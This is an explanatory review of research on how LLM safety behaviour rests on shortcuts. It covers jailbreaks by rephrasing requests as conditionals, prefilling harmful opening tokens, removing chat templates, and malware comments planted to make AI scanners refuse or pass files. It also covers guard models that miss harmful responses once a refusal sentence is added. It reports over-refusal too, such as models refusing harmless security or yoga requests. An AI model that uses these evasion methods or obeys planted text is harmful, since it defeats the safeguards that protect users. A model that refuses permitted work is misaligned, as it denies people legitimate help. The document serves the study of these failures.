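Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a command 1% of the time and to a conditional request 10% of the time. Over ten tries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 9.6% for the command and 65.1% for the conditional request, so the gap grows from 9 points to more than 55. In practice the probability varies from one request to another, so the gap usually grows less. For Gemma-2 2B, the worst grammatical form raised the attack success rate by 60 points over ten tries (ASR@10), but by 24 points when the model gave only its most likely answer.

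The higher rate matters to a developer worried about someone who can send the same request ten times, while the lower rate better describes what happens when an ordinary user phrases a request differently. The two rates are not comparable with each other, and ASR@10 is not comparable with the 20-try rates for the past tense.

The other choice is to report the worst of seven alternative forms. If all seven had a true success rate of 30% and each were measured on 100 separate requests, the highest measured rate would average about 36% by luck alone. Klerings and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling the requests 10,000 times and picking the worst form again each time. They report that the rise held up in all 16 models. The same form came out worst every time, which is the best evidence against luck.

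All 16 models are open and moderate in size, so the rates may not hold for the most capable systems. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that fixed prompt templates were the least successful of four kinds of attack on those two models, but it did not test grammar.

### Whether the model still registers the harm

A model could answer a harmful request phrased as a conditional because the phrasing keeps it from detecting the harm, or because it detects the harm but does not refuse. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining the model's internals.

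A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) it reads as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how these numbers control refusal in 13 open chat models. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. The difference is a direction in the space of activations.

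They did this at every layer and at each token of the *chat template* that follows the instruction. (The template is the set of markers that show who is speaking and where a turn begins.) From these candidates they picked the direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. If r̂ is that direction, scaled to length 1, and x is the model's activations, the strength of the refusal signal is

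R = x · r̂

A higher R makes refusal more likely. Removing this component from the activations stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests, and adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, although steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

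Arditi and colleagues compared harmful with harmless instructions, so their direction could represent either harm or the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by examining requests that three chat models had handled wrongly. At the last token of the user's instruction, the hidden states for harmful requests that a model answered mostly resembled those for harmful requests it refused. At the last token of the template, they resembled those for harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The models therefore seem to encode harm first and the decision to refuse a few tokens later.

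Zhao and colleagues extracted one direction at each position. On Llama-2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. To show that the directions also have different effects, the researchers added a question to each request asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the right answer is "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. Strengthening the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly". Strengthening the refusal direction generally left it at "No", so it made the model more likely to refuse without changing its assessment of the request.

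Results from other models support this separation. *HARC* (2026) found that harm and refusal directions diverge in certain layers across five model families. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) makes a similar argument about requests in languages with little training data. Kwon's *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that refusal in small models depends mainly on harm and secondarily on alarming vocabulary.

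The claim that a model registers the harm in a request and answers anyway is stronger for some models than for others. When Zhao and colleagues used their harm score to detect harmful requests that each model had accepted, it caught 94% of them on Llama-2, but only 59% on Llama-3 and 55% on Qwen2. Persuasive rewordings could also lower the harm score, so some jailbreaks do change how the model assesses a request.

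Klerings and colleagues adapted the same method to grammar. They built a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. It stores the average activations for harmful and for harmless requests, then labels a new request by whichever average its activations are closer to. They trained it on 70% of the requests, all phrased as commands, and tested it on the other 30% in all eight forms. Its accuracy was about 70% in every form, compared with 50% for guessing, while the attack success rate varied widely across forms.

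If the conditional form hid the harm, a probe trained on commands should have done worse on conditionals, but that figure stayed constant. At least where harm is concerned, the result also counts against Andriushchenko and Flammarion's suggestion that refusals fail to carry over because the model represents the past and present tenses differently.

The probe's 70% accuracy is too low to support the researchers' claim that the recognition of harm is "intact". The probe mislabels nearly a third of the requests, and the reported accuracy covers all the requests, not only those that got past the refusals. Gemma-2 2B answered only 24 of the 100 harmful conditional requests in the single-answer test, so most of those 24 could be among the probe's mistakes. Each test set also has only 60 requests, which gives a standard error of about 6 points, so the probe could miss a modest difference between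 grammatical forms. As with probes in general, this one may partly detect topic or vocabulary, which stays the same when the grammar changes.

The refusal counts for Gemma-2 2B support the same conclusion without a probe. If the conditional form had hidden the harm from the model, the difference between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests should have shrunk sharply, but it fell only from 75 points to 68.

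### Tracing refusals back to an "imperative" feature

If the model still detects most of the harm, something else must be lowering the refusal signal. Klerings and colleagues looked for the cause in Gemma-2 2B, using the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found at layer 15.

They needed a way to split the activations into parts that a person can interpret. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes any activation as a combination of a few of them. Researchers had already built such dictionaries for Gemma-2, and a language model had labeled each feature based on the texts that activate it.

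The search had four steps:

1. The researchers collected harmful conditional requests that the model had answered. These should lie near the boundary between answering and refusing, where a small push can change the outcome.
2. For each request, they computed how R would respond to a small change in the activations at layers 1 to 5. They scored each feature by how much strengthening it would raise R, and averaged the scores over the requests.
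3. Using a separate collection of sentences, they kept the 50 highest-scoring features in each layer that were more active in commands than in conditionals.
4. They read the labels, picked features that seemed to concern grammar or phrasing, and tested what happened when they changed the strength of each one.

The strongest feature was in layer 5 and had the label "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands". The researchers added it to the activations at every token of the requests that were not commands. The model then refused all 97 harmful requests it had previously answered across the seven forms. It also refused between 49% and 66% of the harmless requests it had previously answered, depending on the form. Three random features, added at the same strength, turned an average of 18% of the harmful answers into refusals, so disturbing the model accounts for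 some of the effect but not most of it.

Weakening the feature had much less effect. The researchers tried it on the 100 harmful commands, all of which the model had refused. They counted 23% of the refusals as suppressed, but many of the resulting answers were harmless. For example, when asked for an essay in favour of killing older people, the model wrote a lament for a world without them. The model gave harmful help in response to only 8% of the commands.

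Klerings and colleagues describe the mechanism as a soft AND gate. An ordinary AND gate gives an output only when both inputs are on, just as the invented model refuses a request only if it is both harmful and phrased as a command. In a soft AND gate, each input adds to a total, so a high value of one can make up for a low value of the other.

Suppose a model refuses a request when its harm score and grammar score add up to more than 10. A harmful request has a harm score of 8, a harmless request that sounds harmful (a lookalike) has 5, and an everyday request has 0. Phrasing a request as a command adds 3 points, and phrasing it as a conditional adds 1. The model then refuses the harmful command (11) but answers the same request as a conditional (9). If a researcher adds 5 points to the grammar score, the model refuses the harmful conditional (14) and the lookalike conditional (11) but still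 answers the everyday one (6). Real lookalikes vary in how harmful they seem, which would explain why the model switched from answering to refusing for only about half of them.

This also fits a control with 60 everyday requests. Three larger models refused at most 1% of these requests when they were phrased as commands, although the same models refused 10% to 35% of the harmless lookalikes. The control shows that an ordinary command does not cause refusal by itself. It did not involve steering, so it does not show what would happen if the imperative feature were made much stronger.

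The paper's conclusion goes further and calls syntax a "necessary" condition for refusal. Its own results contradict this, since Gemma-2 2B refused 76 of the 100 harmful conditional requests. Syntax affects refusal, but for most harmful requests the harmful content is enough to trigger refusal.

The feature may also not represent grammar alone. The search selected features because strengthening them raises the refusal signal, so it is unsurprising that strengthening them produced refusals. Eight other selected features, with labels such as "queries or requests for information and suggestions", turned 78% to 98% of the harmful answers into refusals. Features that raise the refusal signal just as much but have nothing to do with grammar would be a better comparison than random features, which are easy to outperform.

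The filter in step 3 could also pass a feature that reacts to the kind of text rather than its grammar, because its commands came from a collection based on a television comedy and Wikipedia discussions, while its conditionals came from a different collection. Similar searches on Qwen-2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B found features labeled "instructions" and "phrases related to getting guidance or instructions". Strengthening them turned 97% and 98% of harmful answers into refusals. Those labels describe what the speaker wants at least as much as the grammar of the sentence.

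The strengthening was also severe, at one and a half times the feature's maximum activation on every token of the request. The experiment shows that a signal related to commands can cause refusal, but not how much of the usual difference in refusals between grammatical forms it explains. As a rough comparison, rewriting the commands as conditionals produced 24 harmful answers, while weakening the feature produced 8, so other features probably account for much of the effect.

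### Commands in the training data

This behaviour may originate in post-training. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) compared published versions of the open model Olmo-3 7B from different points in its training. The refusal direction in the finished model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart before post-training. By contrast, the directions for moral content had formed during pretraining, and post-training only rotated them. Klerings and colleagues found that Olmo-3 and Tulu-3 already treated the grammatical forms differently after the first stage of post-training. Later stages widened the difference for some forms and narrowed it for others.

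The researchers then examined the post-training data of three model families. They classified the last sentence of each English prompt as a command or a question. The table gives the share of commands.

| Model family | Supervised examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3 | 87% | 81% | 84% |
| Apertus | 59% | 81% | – |
| Tulu-3 | 73% | 82% | 60% |

Between 96% and 97% of the sentences were in the active voice. The classification leaves out conditionals, although they were the worst form in every model.

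These percentages describe all the prompts, most of which have nothing to do with safety. In Olmo-3 and Tulu-3, the safety prompts had a more even mix of commands and questions. Klerings and colleagues argue that the excess of commands in the rest of the data outweighed this, but a simple count is evidence against their explanation.

Suppose a training set has 900 ordinary prompts, 84% of them commands, and 100 harmful prompts, half of them commands. The rest are questions. The model should answer all the ordinary prompts and refuse all the harmful ones, so it should refuse 50 of the 806 commands (6%) and 50 of the 194 questions (26%). A model that learned from this correlation would be more likely to refuse questions than commands, which is the opposite of what the researchers observed.

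The audit therefore shows that the data are lopsided, but not how that produced the weakness. Refusals may carry over poorly to rare forms of harmful request, whatever the balance in the rest of the data. The researchers' retraining experiment provides better evidence that the data matter. Varying the grammar of the safety examples cut the success rate of conditional requests from 85% to 8%, although the rate for commands rose from zero to 23%.

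### Safety training and the first few words of an answer

Refusal training can also rely on a surface feature of the model's own answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96% of harmful test requests with one of two stock phrases. The base version of the model, which had received no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when the researchers started its answer with an apology and a refusal. For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85% to 1%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal is rarely followed by the requested help.

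Safety training can therefore achieve a good score by changing only the opening. The probability that a model produces a harmful answer h to a request x is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Suppose training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The model will almost never give the harmful answer on its own, but if something else supplies the first token, the rest will follow 90% of the time.

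To check whether real models had learned this, Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of the safety-trained and base models at each token of a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every possible next token and grows as their predictions differ. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57% when given the first 40.

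The researchers trace this to how developers collect examples. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one. To provide it, Qi and colleagues trained the model on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The attack's success rate with five supplied tokens fell from 42% to 3%, and the model lost little general usefulness.

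Later work supports the diagnosis. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that, between tokens 20 and 100 of an answer, training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that when the markers that open the assistant's turn are reinserted deep into a harmful answer, the model's activations still carry a clear signal of harm, mainly at those markers.

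Klerings and colleagues found that a version of Gemma-2 9B with deeper safety training was less sensitive to grammar than the ordinary version, but still sensitive. Such training could help a model stop partway after it begins to answer a harmful conditional request. From the command to the worst form, ASR@10 rose 19 points in the version with this training, compared with 25 points in the ordinary version.

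## Refusals tied to chat formatting and alarming words

Safety training can teach a model to refuse because of surface features other than grammar, such as the usual chat template around a request or a word like "exploit" in it. Liu and colleagues looked for both shortcuts in reasoning models.

In these models, the template also contains a fixed instruction to reason first and answer afterwards. If every harmful request in the safety training uses this template, the model may learn to refuse when it is present and be less careful without it. Alarming words like "exploit" and "vulnerability" are common in requests from hackers, but also in requests from people trying to keep hackers out. An attacker would remove the template to get a harmful answer, or add an alarming word to prevent a helpful one.

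### Defence rates with and without the template

Liu and colleagues gave standard safety training to Qwen3-4B and two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, then sent the models harmful requests with and without the template. The researchers tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the good ones.

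The defence rate in the table is the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer, as classified by the guard model Llama Guard and averaged over three test sets. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that were refused because they sound harmful, also averaged over three test sets.

| Model | Training | Defence with template | Defence without | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
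| DeepSeek 7B | none added | 46.4% | 45.2% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | supervised | 90.2% | 77.4% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek 7B | reinforcement | 99.9% | 93.4% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek 14B | none added | 60.9% | 62.2% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek 14B | supervised | 95.4% | 87.8% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek 14B | reinforcement | 99.5% | 87.9% | 42.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | none added | 70.8% | 57.0% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | supervised | 94.8% | 79.0% | 43.0% |
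| Qwen3-4B | reinforcement | 99.6% | 86.1% | 34.0% |

Without the template, the trained models' defence rates fell by 6.5 to 16 points. This is a real weakness, but most of what the models had learned did not depend on the template. After reinforcement learning, the 7B model still defended against 93% of the requests without the template, up from 45% before training, so it kept about nine-tenths of the gain.

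The size of the drop also depends on the training method. With PPO, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, the 7B model lost 17 points instead of 6.5. Qwen3-4B already had a gap of about 14 points before the researchers trained it, and the gap was almost unchanged afterward, so their reinforcement learning can't have caused it. The clearest evidence that safety training can widen the gap comes from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, whose gap grew from 6 points to between 21 and 25 in three runs of supervised fine-tuning.

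The chat template also marks who is speaking, so removing it may do more than remove a cue for refusal. In one example from the paper, a shop owner asks for fake reviews. A safety-trained model refused when the template was there. Without it, the model reasoned as if it were the owner, planning how to bring customers to "my store". A model could stop refusing just because it has lost track of whose turn it is. A fairer test would replace the template with an unfamiliar one that still marks the turns.

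This shortcut is probably a modest security risk, because anyone who can remove the chat template is normally running a downloaded copy of the model and has stronger options, such as deleting the refusal direction. It is more likely to harm a developer who sets up an open model with the wrong template and loses some of its protection without noticing.

### Three phases of reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues tracked the reward, the over-refusal rate, the template gap and the policy-gradient loss during reinforcement learning. The loss indicates how strongly the rewards are still changing the model.

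Up to about step 40, the reward rose quickly, over-refusal increased and the template gap widened. The researchers infer that the model was learning to give a safe response whenever the template appeared. From about step 40 to step 100, the gap narrowed and the reward stayed near its maximum of 1, but over-refusal kept rising. They interpret this as the model coming to rely on vocabulary instead of formatting. After about step 100, the reward levelled off and the loss fell sharply, so the model had little left to learn from.

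The middle phase is the least certain because the four curves do not measure how much any particular word affected refusals. A model becoming more cautious about sensitive subjects in general could produce the same curves.

### Gradient starvation

The researchers compare the last phase to gradient starvation. A network learns by correcting its errors, so once an easy feature gives the right output, nothing pushes it to learn a harder one. Similarly, a student who notices that the longest option on every multiple-choice test is correct will get full marks, receive no corrections, and never learn the subject.

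GRPO, the main reinforcement-learning method in the study, makes this easy to see. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the method compares each answer's reward R with the average for the group:

A = (R − mean) / standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose the model writes four answers to a harmful request, two refusals with a reward of 1 and two harmful answers with a reward of 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A is +1 for the refusals and −1 for the harmful answers, and the model learns to refuse. Once all four answers are refusals, every reward equals the mean, so every A is 0 (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). The request then provides no further training signal, even if the model refuses because of the word "exploit" rather than the harm.

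The 7B model stopped learning while it was still failing on most harmless requests that sounded harmful. That failure suggests a shortcut, but the vanishing signal alone does not, because a model that had learned the intended rule would also earn full reward and stop learning.

Harmless requests in the training data could have corrected this, but the standard training apparently included none, since the researchers added them as part of their repair. If so, a model that refused everything would have earned full reward, and the 74% reflects one-sided training data more than reinforcement learning itself. The model did not refuse everything, though, as it still solved 91.8% of a set of hard maths problems, compared with 92.8% before. Either the words or the subject of the sensitive-sounding requests must have set off the refusals.

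Liu and colleagues also offer a mathematical account, which they call heuristic and do not present as a general theorem. In it, the model predicts its response as a weighted sum of two features:

ŷ = θ_C C + θ_S S

C is the meaning of the request, which varies widely, and S is a shortcut feature that is almost constant. Training adjusts each weight θ in proportion to the prediction error times the weight's feature. The adjustments to θ_S are consistent across examples, while those to θ_C are noisy, so the model learns θ_S first. If the correct response is nearly always the same refusal, S alone can predict it, so the error falls to zero and θ_C stops changing. Math problems have different answers, which S can't predict, so errors remain and the model keeps learning from C.

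This is a linear model with two uncorrelated inputs, which is much simpler than a language model. It describes the template, which is the same in every prompt, better than it describes alarming words, which vary. It also assumes that refusal is nearly always the correct response in the training data. If the data include harmless requests in the same template, a constant no longer predicts the correct response and the error does not vanish.

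### The same words with a harmless purpose

To test the role of vocabulary more directly, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a harmless counterpart to each of 150 harmful requests. Each counterpart kept the words that had most affected refusals but had an innocent purpose, such as study or defending a system. After standard reinforcement learning, the 7B model treated the two sets almost alike. It defended against 98.67% of the harmful requests and failed to help fully with 94.67% of the harmless ones. Mislabelled requests can't explain much of this, because a human expert judged 98.67% of the counterparts harmless.

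However, the test does not isolate the effect of single words. The harmless version of a request could keep up to 15 tokens of the original, or half of a shorter request, and would usually share its subject. The test lacks a third set of requests with the same harmless purposes but without the alarming words. If the model had refused those too, the words would not be the cause of the refusals.

The scoring is also strict, counting an answer as a false refusal unless it helps fully and without needless warnings. Some of the 94.67% may therefore be useful answers with a warning attached. The same may be true of the 74% average, which comes from only 100 prompts in each of three test sets. But the researchers' repair lowered the figure for the harmless partners to 32.67% under the same scoring, so a model of this size can tell the harmless prompt from the harmful one in many of the pairs.

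### From XSTest to current models

Over-refusal and jailbreaks can come from the same fault. A model that judges requests by the word "exploit" will refuse a harmless request that contains it and may answer a harmful one that doesn't.

XSTest, from 2023, is the best-known test of whether models refuse harmless requests. It has 250 harmless prompts that use alarming words, similar to "How do I kill a frozen program?" (an invented example). Liu and colleagues' 7B model refused none of a sample of these prompts before safety training, and 70% after reinforcement learning. On FalseReject, a newer set written to provoke false refusals, its false refusal rate rose from 4% to 94%.

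Such rates are not typical of current commercial models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found little room left for improvement on the classic over-refusal sets. This may be partly because developers have had three years to train their models on prompts like those in XSTest.

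Refusals are also uncommon in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) measured them on 100,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Beam, an open-weight model, refused 2.3%, Nemotron 3 Ultra 2.7% and GPT-OSS-120B 4.3%. Some of the refused prompts may have been harmful, so the share of mistaken refusals is probably lower. But according to the report, Beam helped less often with harmless requests on safety-related subjects, which are rare in a sample of everyday conversations.

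A low refusal rate can also mean that a model answers everything. *RefusalBench* (2026) argues that refusal rates rank frontier models incorrectly on prompts about biological research. It therefore supplements its 141 main prompts with 15 that a model should refuse at least 95% of the time.

### Defenders who sound like attackers

A vocabulary shortcut would do the most damage in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders use the same terms. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate prompts from a competition in which student teams defended live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, together refused 12.2% of them.

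Models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained at least one of 11 attack terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of prompts that contained none. Claims that the work was authorised were also associated with more refusals. Models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned the competition or a "blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of the rest, and they refused 50% of prompts that contained both an attack term and a sign of authorisation. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust such claims because jailbreakers often make them.

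The 2.72 figure is weaker evidence for a vocabulary shortcut than it looks. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups of prompts as semantically equivalent, but they were different requests from different moments in the competition, and those with attack terms may have involved riskier tasks. The appendix describes a test of removing the attack terms from refused prompts, but the instructions printed there are to remove the claims of authorisation and keep the attack terms.

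The method of counting refusals could also inflate the ratio. It searched answers for fixed phrases, including "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about a suspicious file might well contain. In a check of 200 answers, it marked 50% as refusals, while human readers marked 35%. The error may be largest for prompts with attack terms, since those prompts call for discussing malicious code.

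Attack terms account for few of the refusals. The published rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained one, and that these produced about 36 of the 291 refusals, or about one in eight. Campbell and colleagues found the same when they trained classifiers to predict which prompts the models would refuse. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a refused prompt above an answered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.572 using only the attack terms and the signs of authorisation, compared with 0.827 using embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a whole prompt. The models were probably reacting to a prompt's overall resemblance to harmful requests, of which single words are only a small part.

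### Planting alarming text in a defender's files

An attacker who can trigger false refusals in someone else's system can use them for *denial of service*, an attack that stops a system from doing its job. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) showed in laboratory tests that an attacker could exploit a safeguard's false alarms to block legitimate requests. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) extended the idea to systems that look up documents before answering, where text planted in a document can lead the model to refuse an ordinary question. The paper also notes that a model may ignore the alarming text and answer the user, which makes the attack harder.

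Malware authors have begun trying to trigger such refusals in AI scanners. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, used in an attack on a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asked for help with building a nuclear weapon. Computers skip comments when they run a program, so the text did not affect how the script ran. It was apparently meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code. Other researchers had found similar policy-triggering text in malicious Python packages. ESET reports no evidence that the comment stopped a scanner.

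If a scanner did refuse, an alarming word might not be the reason. A request for help with a nuclear weapon is harmful in its meaning as well as its wording, and a model should refuse it when a user makes it. The scanner's mistake would be to treat text inside a file as a request from its user, which is why ESET classes the technique as a simple prompt injection.

Few studies have measured how well planted text triggers refusals. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on turning scrambled code back into readable code. Inactive text in the code, including legal threats and references to weapons, had no effect in any of seven tests, and the model identified it as dead code or as an attempted prompt injection. The description of the task mattered much more. Given one piece of code that contained no malware, the model refused all five requests that presented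 the task as security work and none of the five ordinary requests. If that result holds beyond this small sample, defenders may set off more refusals with their own instructions than attackers do with planted text.

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026), from Cisco's threat-research group Talos, gives a larger figure. Fetterman examined 84 malware samples, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, that contained text meant to influence AI analysis. The best techniques turned the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. This figure covers more than induced refusals, because some techniques use comments that label the file harmless. Defenders can search for the text because it has to be readable to affect a model.

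The damage from a refusal depends on how the surrounding software handles it. If the software treats a missing verdict as a clean one, the malware gets through. Zscaler, another security company, therefore advises that a scanner's refusal should send a file for closer inspection and never clear it. This prevents the error but leaves more work for people. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* points out that waiting for a person to step in can give an intruder time to finish. Cisco has a commercial interest here, since it sells security products and argues for letting customers set their own limits on AI tools, but the delay is a problem even for a defender whose software handles every refusal correctly.

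## Shortcuts in safety classifiers and internal detectors

Chat models sometimes answer harmful requests, so developers add detectors. A guard model can check the user's prompt before the chat model receives it and the response before the user sees it. A probe uses the chat model's internal activations to estimate whether the prompt is harmful. Probes need little extra computation because the chat model has to compute those activations anyway.

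A second layer helps most when it fails on different inputs from the first. Suppose a chat model answers 10% of harmful requests and a guard misses 10% of harmful answers. If the two fail independently, users receive harmful answers to 1% of harmful requests. If the guard misses exactly the answers that the chat model gives, the figure is 10%, the same as with no guard. An attacker who knows a shortcut in the guard can push the figure towards 10%.

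### How refusal language becomes a sign of safety

Developers train guards that check responses on prompts paired with responses, each labelled harmful or harmless. They often get the harmless responses from models with safety training, which tend to refuse harmful prompts, and the harmful responses from models without it. Nearly all the refusals are then labelled harmless. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) counted the labels on responses to harmful prompts in two public training sets.

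| Type of response | Label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal | harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance | harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance | harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

A guard that called every refusal harmless and everything else harmful would be right on 89% of the WildGuardMix examples and 93% of the GR-Train examples. No refusal in WildGuardMix is labeled harmful, so more data of the same kind would never correct a guard that had learned to treat every refusal as harmless.

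The labels are reasonable, since a real refusal is almost always harmless. The problem is a response that declines to help and then helps anyway. The count is also based on labels rather than phrases, so some of the 8,341 harmful responses may contain a sentence of refusal. If they do, the zero count overstates how closely wording and label are linked.

### Nine guards and one added sentence

To find out whether guards had learned the shortcut, Feng and colleagues took harmful responses and added a sentence of refusal, leaving everything else as it was. They tried three such sentences, based on common refusals in the WildGuardMix data, and measured the *detection failure rate*:

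detection failure rate = (harmful responses caught as written, but missed with at least one of the three sentences) / (all harmful responses)

The detection failure rate counts only the additional misses. If a guard catches 70 of 100 harmful responses and misses 20 of those when a refusal is added, its detection failure rate is 20%, but it now misses 50 in total. The table therefore also gives the share that each guard caught before any change. The last column gives the results of the same test with three control sentences that refuse nothing, such as a fact about geography. All the added sentences are at the start of the response. The 282 harmful responses come from WildGuardTest, the test set that goes with WildGuardMix.

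| Guard | Training data | Caught as written | Lost with a refusal | Lost with a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 67.4% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 74.1% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 75.5% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | undisclosed | 64.2% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | undisclosed | 62.4% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | undisclosed | 76.6% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
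| Qwen3Guard 8B | undisclosed | 81.2% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 71.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 64.9% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard did worst by a wide margin. It had already missed about a third of the harmful responses, and with the added refusal it caught only about 30% of the total. That share would be higher if the refusal also made it flag responses it had missed before, which the 37.7% rate doesn't count. Reporting the worst of three sentences did not inflate that rate, because one apologetic sentence produced all of it.

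Any added sentence makes a guard lose a few detections, so the difference between the last two columns matters more than the failure rate. The difference is 37 points for WildGuard and between 10 and 17 for the two GuardReasoner models and the small Llama Guard. For the other five guards it is less than 4 points, or at most 11 responses out of 282. The test therefore gives clear evidence of the shortcut in four of the nine guards when the sentence is added at the start of a response.

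A fragment of the sentence with no refusal in it had no effect on WildGuard. A bare statement of inability made it miss 4.6% of the harmful responses, a complete refusal 21.4%, and a complete refusal with an apology 37.7%. WildGuard seems to respond more to how plainly the text refuses than to any single word.

Five of the guards also label whether a response is a refusal. Their harm verdicts often changed even when they had not mistaken the response for a refusal. When an added sentence changed the verdict from harmful to harmless, the refusal label also changed in 62% of cases for WildGuard and 19% for Qwen3Guard 8B. The shortcut and the recognition of refusals seem to be partly separate inside these models, and Feng and colleagues could suppress much of the shortcut by disabling certain components.

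### Where the sentence stands and how large the guard is

The safety training that Qi and colleagues studied in chat models was concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. The guards' shortcut also appears when the refusal comes later in the response. On WildGuardTest, WildGuard's failure rate was 19% with the refusal in the middle and 20% with it at the end. On Aegis2 Test, WildGuard's failure rates were 55% at the start, 56% in the middle and 59% at the end. The small Llama Guard did much worse with the refusal at the end (39% on Aegis2 Test) than at the start (8%). However, the published controls cover only the start, so it is uncertain how much of the effect at the other positions comes from refusal language.

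Smaller guards were usually more vulnerable. In the three families with two sizes, the smaller model's failure rate averaged 6 to 7.5 points higher across both test sets and all positions. Two individual comparisons were exceptions, and three families is a small sample. Still, developers have a reason to choose a small guard, because it may have to process every message.

Feng and colleagues inserted the refusal sentences themselves, so they measured a weakness in the guards but not how often an attacker could exploit it. In use, the chat model writes the response, and Qi and colleagues found that when a response opens with a refusal, the model tends to go on refusing. That tendency protects the guard only when the refusal comes first, and the guards also failed when it came later.

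### Does the training data explain the difference?

For the two guards trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it, adding refusals caused hardly more missed detections than adding control sentences. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 synthetic harmless responses to the dataset. These include direct refusals, explanations of why something is dangerous, offers of another kind of help and attempts to change the subject. Feng and colleagues consider the difference between guards consistent with their account of the training data.

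This is a correlation across a handful of guards that also differ in other ways, and Feng and colleagues did not retrain any guard on altered data. The 5,200 responses also don't directly counter the shortcut, which is to treat any response containing a refusal as harmless. They teach a guard that a harmless response need not contain a refusal, but contradicting the shortcut would take *harmful* responses that contain one. Perhaps the added variety makes refusal language a less useful clue, so the guard comes to rely on others. Training the same guard with and without the added responses would show whether they weaken the shortcut.

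### Question words that make a prompt look harmless

Guards that check prompts can have shortcuts of their own. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, looked for words that go with one label in a guard's training data. They scored each word w and label y by

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

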